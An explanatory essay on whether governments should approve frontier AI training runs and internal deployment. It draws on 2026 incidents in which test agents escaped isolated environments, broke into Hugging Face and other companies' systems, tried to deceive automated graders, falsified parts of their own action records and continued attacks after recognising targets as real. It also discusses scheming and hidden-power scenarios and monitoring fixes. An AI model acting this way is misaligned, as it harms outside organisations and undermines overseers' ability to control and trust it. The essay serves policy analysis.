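# Whether governments should have to approve AI training runs and internal use of AI models

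## Approval gates and the stages of an AI model's life

An approval gate is a point in an AI model's life that the developer may not pass without a government's permission. Companies in other industries have long needed such permission, for example to sell a new drug, run a nuclear power station or open a bank. The debate in AI is mainly about whether frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, should face a gate, and at what stage.

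Most rules for frontier models take effect at release, when people outside the company first get access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to the law for ordinary products, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the risk comes from use outside the company. These assumptions fit AI badly because a developer can use a model internally long before release, and may use it to help build the next model. Some people therefore want to require government approval before a developer starts a large training run or uses a new model internally.

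### From plan to public release

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how the developer of a frontier model first secures a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, which it either owns or rents from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Before any model exists, the developer also collects and cleans the training data and decides how much computation to use.

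Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a structure of random numbers, called weights. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through it while software adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

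Later training, called post-training, makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones, and they typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. This stage needs less computation than pretraining, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, more than from making models bigger.

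That finding affects how "training run" should be defined. If the term covered only pretraining, a developer could make an existing base model far more capable without starting a training run. Defining a training run as the computation that produces a model or substantially changes its abilities avoids this problem, but somebody then has to decide what counts as a substantial change.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company finished in early 2026, shows the remaining stages in sequence. During training, Anthropic saved snapshots of the model at various points, and it kept a version without safeguards for some tests. Early signs suggested that the model would be very strong. The company was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would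 not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, but would give a small number of partners who maintain important software access for cyber defence only. By June the public had access to a related model, Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes as the publicly accessible version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.

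Anthropic's staff worked for six weeks with a model that the company then decided not to offer to the public. Anthropic had imposed the 24-hour review on itself, and no official was involved. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, during monitored internal use. A government reviewer with the same day and the same tests would probably have missed it too.

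Internal use, which much of the literature calls internal deployment, means putting a model to work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Kwon and Casper separate it from development by asking whether the system is operational, that is, performing tasks and generating value. In practice the two are hard to separate, since engineers who try a half-trained snapshot on real code are testing it and using it at the same time. Employees may also use a more powerful version than customers ever get, with fewer safeguards and with permission to run code on company servers or launch training runs. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and think it likely that a growing number will stay there, possibly for as long as they are used.

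Release means giving anyone outside the developer access, whether through a paid service, an arrangement with selected partners or a download of the weights.

A government could require permission at any of these stages. The later the gate, the more there is for an official to examine.

| Point in the model's life | What the permission would cover | What an official could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Using a large cluster, or starting the training run | Plans, security arrangements, results from smaller trial models |
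| During training | Carrying on with the run, or moving to later training | Snapshots of the model and early test results |
| Start of internal use | Letting staff or other AI systems work with the model | The trained model, its test results, the planned uses and safeguards |
| Access for selected partners | Sharing the model with named outsiders | All of this, plus experience from internal use |
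| Public release | Selling access or publishing the weights | All of this, plus the partners' experience |

But a late gate leaves more time for something to go wrong before the government reviews the model. Thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist, and refusing to approve the model's release does not recover a stolen copy.

### Five legal tools

Permission is the strictest requirement a government can impose in advance, and it is easy to confuse with milder ones. A restaurant owner is likely to face all of these requirements.

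*Registration* comes first. A restaurant owner enters the business in an official register, so the state knows that the restaurant exists and who runs it, but has not judged whether it should open. An AI register would work the same way, listing the companies that train frontier models.

*Notification* is a duty to tell the government something without having to wait for its permission. A restaurant owner reports a new waiter to the tax office, for example, but the waiter can start work without the office's approval. A government could likewise require developers to report a planned training run or a serious accident.

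A *licence for a company* works like a liquor licence. A restaurant needs one before it serves its first drink, but can then serve drinks every night without asking again. The authority can take the licence away if the restaurant breaks its conditions.

*Approval of a single act* is closer to a building permit, where an owner has to apply separately for each wall they want to knock down. For AI, officials would review each large training run, or each new model before staff start to use it, whereas a licensed company could go from one run to the next without new approval.

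A *stop order* halts an activity that needed no permission, as when a health inspector finds rats and closes a kitchen. A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would let the government go to court to block or halt an AI system's development, internal use or outside use if other safeguards had failed to prevent a serious threat.

Only the licence and the single approval create approval gates. Registration and notification give the government information, and a stop order depends on somebody noticing the problem in time.

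Legislators can also combine these tools. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, sketches a scheme with three licences. Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A simpler scheme would grant one licence before development begins and attach conditions that last through training and deployment. Or the law could require a licence only for deployment, but make it depend on how safely and securely the developer had trained the model. This last version gives a developer that plans to sell the model a reason to train it carefully, but it has much less influence on one that means to keep the model for itself.

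### Where the idea came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early proposal. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper starts from three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have it, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft.

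The paper defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Some of its authors preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capability alone. Otherwise, they noted, a regulator has to estimate how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply. One way around this that the paper considered was a compute threshold, where a rule applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

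The proposal had three parts: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of making developers comply. The options for compliance ranged from voluntary certification, through an authority with power to fine, to licences. A licence to deploy a model widely would resemble the approval of a new drug. More unusually, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a licence to develop a model might be a useful complement, and they gave several reasons. A model can be stolen or leaked before deployment. Companies use models internally and test them with hired workers before any wide release, which blurs the line between developing and deploying. A company may also never intend to release a model, but use it to produce intellectual property that it sells in another form.

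A development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper's nearest comparison is experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights.

The authors thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also listed ways a licensing system could go wrong, such as entrenching licence holders or giving governments a power they might abuse.

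The idea reached the US Senate within months. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reports that the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley announced a framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023, and that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. The text from Blumenthal's office called for an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with it if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or if their models served high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. The framework would license companies but included no separate approval for training runs or internal use.

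Since then, California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to disclose their safety practices, while Congress has passed no licensing law. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on voluntary testing that disclaims any licensing requirement, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). But that same month the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls these actions a de facto licensing scheme.

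### Two questions about permission

A government could require a developer to get permission before it starts a large training run, before it uses a new model internally, or before it releases the model. The question of internal use arises above all for AI research automation, the use of AI models to design, train and test further models. Someone who supports approval before release could still support or oppose it at either earlier stage.

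Many people would put the check at release. In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way calls for a mandatory review of frontier models before public release. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would similarly require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and penalize those that do not, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Kwon and Casper found that the act's enforcement provisions would apply only when a company releases a system externally.

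A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would require approval much earlier in a model's life. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), developers would in effect need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on advanced AI at all.

Rules on internal use have some less predictable supporters. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is wary of new regulation in general, but sees a duty to evaluate internal models before they help build their successors as one of the more practical ideas, at least in principle. Lorica also asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. A duty to evaluate is not in itself an approval gate, because the developer might judge the results.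 Stix and colleagues also recommend tests before internal use, but they address their advice to companies and would have internal boards supervise the decision.

One can consistently support an approval gate before training but not before internal use. A large training run is a distinct event with a start date, and it creates something worth stealing even if nobody ever uses it. Internal use has no such clear boundaries. Developers can retrain internal systems and connect them to one another continuously, as Kwon and Casper note, so a system approved in March may be quite different by May.

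It also makes sense to require approval after training rather than before. Before a run there is no model to test, and Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. After training, an official can look at test results and ask what the company wants the model to do and what the model will have access to.

Requiring approval only at release avoids both difficulties and does not interfere with research inside the companies. The case for it depends on the assumption that a model can do little serious harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

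## Harm from models that have not been released

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A law requiring approval only at release would not have applied to that prototype.

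A model can do serious harm while only its developer has access to it, and the harm may already have happened by the time the developer asks for permission to release it. This is the main argument against relying on government approval at release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, which pursue a task over many steps and can run commands on a computer. OpenAI meant them to work separately, in an environment cut off from the internet.

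According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began during training runs in May, when agents started leaving messages for one another on an internal software service. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without authorisation, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

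By the next day agents were on the internet again. On 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and over the following three days agents broke into the company's own systems. They needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrative access in several clusters of machines. By the end they had

- run their own code on 41 production servers,
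- taken full control of at least one production machine,
- obtained production credentials and some internal data, and
- downloaded four private code repositories.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own infrastructure, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

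Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Another internal alarm on 19 July led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. That was a week after the attack ended, and about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff had first seen agents on the internet without authorisation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

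Two models took part. The main one was the internal-only prototype, which only a small number of OpenAI staff used. OpenAI had trained it to persist at hard tasks and to collaborate with other agents. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. It is about the same size as the prototype, and OpenAI offers it to customers. Both ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities.

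In later tests, OpenAI found that its normal product setup, which includes the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is a problem for requiring approval at release, because an official reviewing a product would mainly look at the version customers will use, and the dangerous versions in July were ones that customers never see.

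### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI tools, which they say were often unreliable.

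They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, although press accounts often described the attack as an attempt to steal them. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they did it anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

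The investigation had limits that could also affect what a regulator would learn from a similar one. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could redact any non-public information, although the investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves. They also had no mandate to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how training had produced the behaviour, and a government deciding whether to let such a model run would want to know both.

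### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organisations, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company.

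The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data, and continued after its reasoning had identified the system as real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but decided it was not, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was not part of the exercise. All three models had been through safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products.

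The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach by then had noticed anything.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reproduces the company's statement, in which Meta blames a "misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving a Muse Spark model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was unintentionally available in a few of its tests and that some models took offensive action in the real world.

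In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) called the incidents at the three companies the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models launching unauthorised attacks on real people and companies. She asked how the safety controls on Meta's internal models differ from those on its public ones, and who in the company may approve running a model with reduced safeguards. The company currently chooses who can give that approval.

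It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has a list of 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, ranging from faked results to escapes from test environments. Because the list is so broad, it is a poor measure of how often unreleased models hurt outsiders.

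### Loss of control and hidden power

The damage in July was serious for Hugging Face but repairable. A year earlier, Stix and colleagues had described two ways internal use could do far more harm.

The first is loss of control. It starts when a company fails to notice that one of its systems is "scheming", meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company puts the system to work on AI research, or even uses it in place of its safety researchers. This work gives the system access to resources inside the company, so it can gain influence by doing its job. If nobody detects the scheming, the system can keep gaining access while it helps to build the next models.

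Requiring approval at release would do little to prevent this, because every step takes place inside the company. It might help if the developer also wanted to sell the system, since the tests for approval could uncover the scheming. But those tests would come after a period of internal use, perhaps a long one. If the system had already helped train its successor or design its successor's tests, an official reviewing the successor would be relying on evidence that the scheming system had helped produce.

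The events of July only partly support this scenario. OpenAI found that models had tried to deceive the automated graders and had openly discussed doing so in their reasoning, but it found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing published about the incident suggests that they had a longer-term plan. But hundreds of agents worked together for days, against their developer's wishes, before anyone at the company understood what was happening. The kind of scheming that Stix and colleagues describe remains hypothetical, but their assumption that a company might fail to notice misbehaviour by its own models looks more plausible than it did in 2025.

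In the second scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, a company uses its models to improve its models, and progress inside the company becomes so fast that they call it an internal "intelligence explosion". If the speed-up became large enough, the company, or a few people in control of it, could gather economic and political power without outsiders being able to see it. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

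Requiring approval only before release has even less effect here. The company gains its power by using the model, which it can do for years without giving anyone else access. Officials would see only the models that the company chose to submit, which might be far weaker than the ones it was using.

One objection is that a company that wants to profit from a secret model eventually has to sell something, buy something or influence somebody, and competition law and criminal law apply to those actions. But these laws work best when the authorities have some idea of what is going on, and in this scenario the company keeps that secret. This scenario is also the more speculative of the two, because it requires both very rapid progress and a company willing to abuse the result.

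### The incentive to keep the strongest model in-house

A rule that covers only release could also make internal use more attractive. A developer that keeps its model in-house avoids the cost and delay of a review and the chance of a refusal, and can still use the model for its own work.

Stix and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to keep models internal even without a rule requiring approval for release. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. A company that can automate their work may pull ahead of its rivals, then use that lead to get further ahead. Competitors also learn what is possible when a company offers the model to customers. Stix and colleagues therefore expected that companies might cut back on external release, and such a rule would give them one more reason to do so.

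Companies already keep some strong models for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, data generation and work by agents. Anthropic described it as noticeably better for many internal tasks and had no current plans to release it. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. OpenAI's prototype in the July incident was also meant only for research.

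Developers keep other models in-house for longer because they consider them dangerous. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April for this reason. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

No company in these cases said that it was trying to avoid regulation. The cases show that keeping a strong model in-house is practical and that companies find such models useful, but not how a licensing law would change their decisions about release.

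Developers also have a strong incentive to release models, because training is expensive and they earn much of the money back by selling access. But a developer can sell a weaker model and keep its best one for its own research.

Officials may find a developer's best model too dangerous and refuse to approve its release. This protects the public from the risks of wide access, such as criminals using the model. But the developer still has the model, and its staff can keep using it unless another rule prevents that.

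### Would an approval gate have prevented the July incident?

It does not follow from all this that an earlier gate would have protected Hugging Face.

An official asked to approve the training run in advance would have seen a plan for a model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and nothing about the planned model's size would have suggested special danger. The worrying behaviour developed during training. OpenAI found that cheating and agents' probing of systems they had no reason to access increased over the course of the runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded both. An official reviewing the training halfway through might have noticed this, but would have needed better monitoring than OpenAI had, because OpenAI only recognised the pattern when it went back over the records after the attack.

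Requiring approval before internal use would have put the check closer to the incident, but the incident arose in a safety test, which a rule exempting safety research might not have covered. Requiring approval is also circular, because officials need test results to decide whether a model is safe to use, and in July the testing caused the harm.

It is also unclear whether officials with good test results would have refused approval. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

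Ordinary security rules seem able to address many of the failures. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to configuration errors, and Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a flaw in what the model is inclined to do. Someone should have checked whether the test machines could reach the internet, and a law could require that check without requiring permission to run the test.

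Most of the fixes are of the same kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new tool that spots attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI has restricted network access, added layers of isolation and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Blunt Rochester also asked for federal standards on testing and containment and for a duty to disclose, but did not mention licences. Existing law also gives authorities some power after an incident. Alabama's attorney general, for example, has sent OpenAI a subpoena.

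The OpenAI case fits this account less well than the other two, because its agents overcame controls that the company believed were adequate, partly by using previously unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a fixed list of security requirements will go out of date, and somebody will have to judge whether each model's containment is strong enough for that model. Requiring approval would give that judgement to a public official but would not make it any easier, and in 2026 neither the companies nor outside experts had a reliable way to make it.

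Requiring government approval could have mattered most at two moments when OpenAI already had evidence of trouble. On 27 June its staff let a test continue after an alarm, and on 7 July the company resumed cyber testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. The people who made these decisions worked for the company that wanted the results, and the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. An official with the power to keep the tests stopped might have asked for a fuller explanation before letting them continue. This would have required only a rule that testing stops after a serious breach and needs permission to restart, not approval for every training run or every internal use. For such a rule to work, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to the government within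 hours.

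## AI that speeds up AI research

Supporters of approval worry most about companies using AI internally to automate AI research. A company can do this work with only its own staff and computers, and it needs no buyers because the product is its own next model. Outsiders may therefore not hear about the work, whereas they will hear about a company using an unreleased model to design medicines, because that requires laboratories, trials and eventually buyers.

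An AI model that helps build the next one may produce a model that is better at AI research, which can then help build a stronger successor. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the term loosely. It can mean that AI helps people with parts of the work, as it already does, or that AI runs the whole process alone. At Google DeepMind, AI systems help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

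A 10% speedup in research would be merely useful, but AI that makes research several times faster could give a company the hidden power that Stix and colleagues fear. For a long time, the evidence on how much AI speeds up research came mostly from the AI companies, and some of it was poor. A May review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

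### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic later gave METR much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

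The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thinks the earlier Anthropic figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

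A better training method can also speed up progress, even if people do all the research. In April, Epoch AI, the research institute behind the original index, found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

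Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR reports that, to avoid helping other developers, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a weakness of any inspection that depends on the company's invitation.

Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos. That interpretation no longer fits once the internal models are included.

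### Google DeepMind's measurements

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

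The 88% figure is weaker evidence against a large speed-up than it looks, because it measures human involvement rather than speed. An engineer who directs ten AI agents contributes to every change they make, but may still get far more done than before. The steady index is better evidence.

But six weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November, company chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The article notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this self-improvement runs on its own.

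Both statements can be true. The four models make different trade-offs between speed and depth, so more frequent releases do not mean that the best model is improving faster. AI could also be doing a large share of the research while overall progress stays steady, if each improvement takes more work to find than the last. But the October index, as a measurement, remains a better guide to DeepMind's pace than a remark in an interview.

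### What each number measures

Even within one company, estimates of how much AI speeds up research vary widely depending on the measure. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company admits in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies that researchers' effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

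AI can also increase people's speed more than the value of their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made them about three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason is that people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. An experiment would be more reliable than a survey, but when METR (2026) tried to compare developers' work with and without AI, it found that 30% to 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

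Much of the gain in researchers' speed does not carry over into faster progress. Cotra (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires algorithms to contribute three, so researchers must find algorithmic improvements three times as fast.

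Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' labour and the square root of computing power for experiments. If only labour speeds up, it has to become nine times as fast for discoveries to come three times as fast. Cotra's own range for the speed-up in labour is four to nine times, and rises to perhaps ten because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models.

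This model may be too simple, but it explains how a company's daily work can change dramatically while its results change much less. It also suggests that the supply of chips could slow the loop down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the results at Anthropic rule out the strongest version of this view, since progress has already doubled without being held back by computing power, but still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow progress later.

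*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour on METR's largely software-based tasks. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

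A computer can check the answers to those tasks, which also makes them easier to train on. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

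AI research needs both work that is easy to check, such as making a training program run faster, and work that is not, such as choosing a research direction. A bad choice of direction may take months to show. A company whose progress depends mostly on easily checked work will gain more from today's models. The assessment of Anthropic concerned well-specified tasks, so it may overstate how much faster the company's models are improving at other tasks.

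### How much progress outsiders miss

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January, uses it for AI research and releases it on 1 July. During those six months the model multiplies the speed of the company's overall AI progress by *m*. On 1 July outsiders see what the company could do in January, but by then it has made further progress that would have taken 6 × *m* months at the old pace.

Any company that waits half a year gets six of those months as a head start, and the rest comes from the speed-up. The last column of the table extends Cotra's arithmetic to other values of *m*. It again assumes that algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally and leaves out the extra effort needed as easy improvements run out.

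| Speed-up (*m*) | Progress outsiders have missed, in months at the old pace | Part due to the speed-up | How much faster researchers would have to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 9 times |
| 5 | 30 | 24 | 81 times |

The example assumes a constant *m* and perfect secrecy. In practice *m* could rise within the six months as the company starts using better models, or fall as it runs short of computing power. Leaks, publications and staff who change jobs would let outsiders catch up a little.

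Judging by the last column, a fivefold speed-up seems unlikely unless AI also finds ways to learn more from each experiment or the company gets many more chips. But a company can build a long hidden lead without a speed-up that large. Even with *m* at only 1.1, a developer that kept its best model in-house for two years would be more than 26 months ahead of what outsiders had seen.

### What size of speed-up would justify approval

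A speed-up of 1.1 would not justify requiring approval for internal use. It adds less than three weeks of hidden progress in half a year, so a review that delayed research by a month would lose the company more time than the speed-up had saved. Such a small speed-up would also be very hard to detect, since METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Other dangers of internal use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, might still justify rules, but research automation would add little to the case for them.

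The argument is much stronger if AI makes research five times faster. By the time the company released its model, it would be two and a half years ahead of the evidence available to everyone else. Mistakes in controlling its newer models could carry over into several generations before an outsider had looked at one. It is hard to see why the company alone should decide whether to continue. However, no published measurement comes near a speed-up that large.

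A speed-up of 2 is the difficult case, and it is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, uses the same number in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in a filing for its sale of shares that it might soon reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

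Anthropic's handling of its early warning threshold is an argument against leaving the decision to the developer. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company considered it plausible that the overall figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

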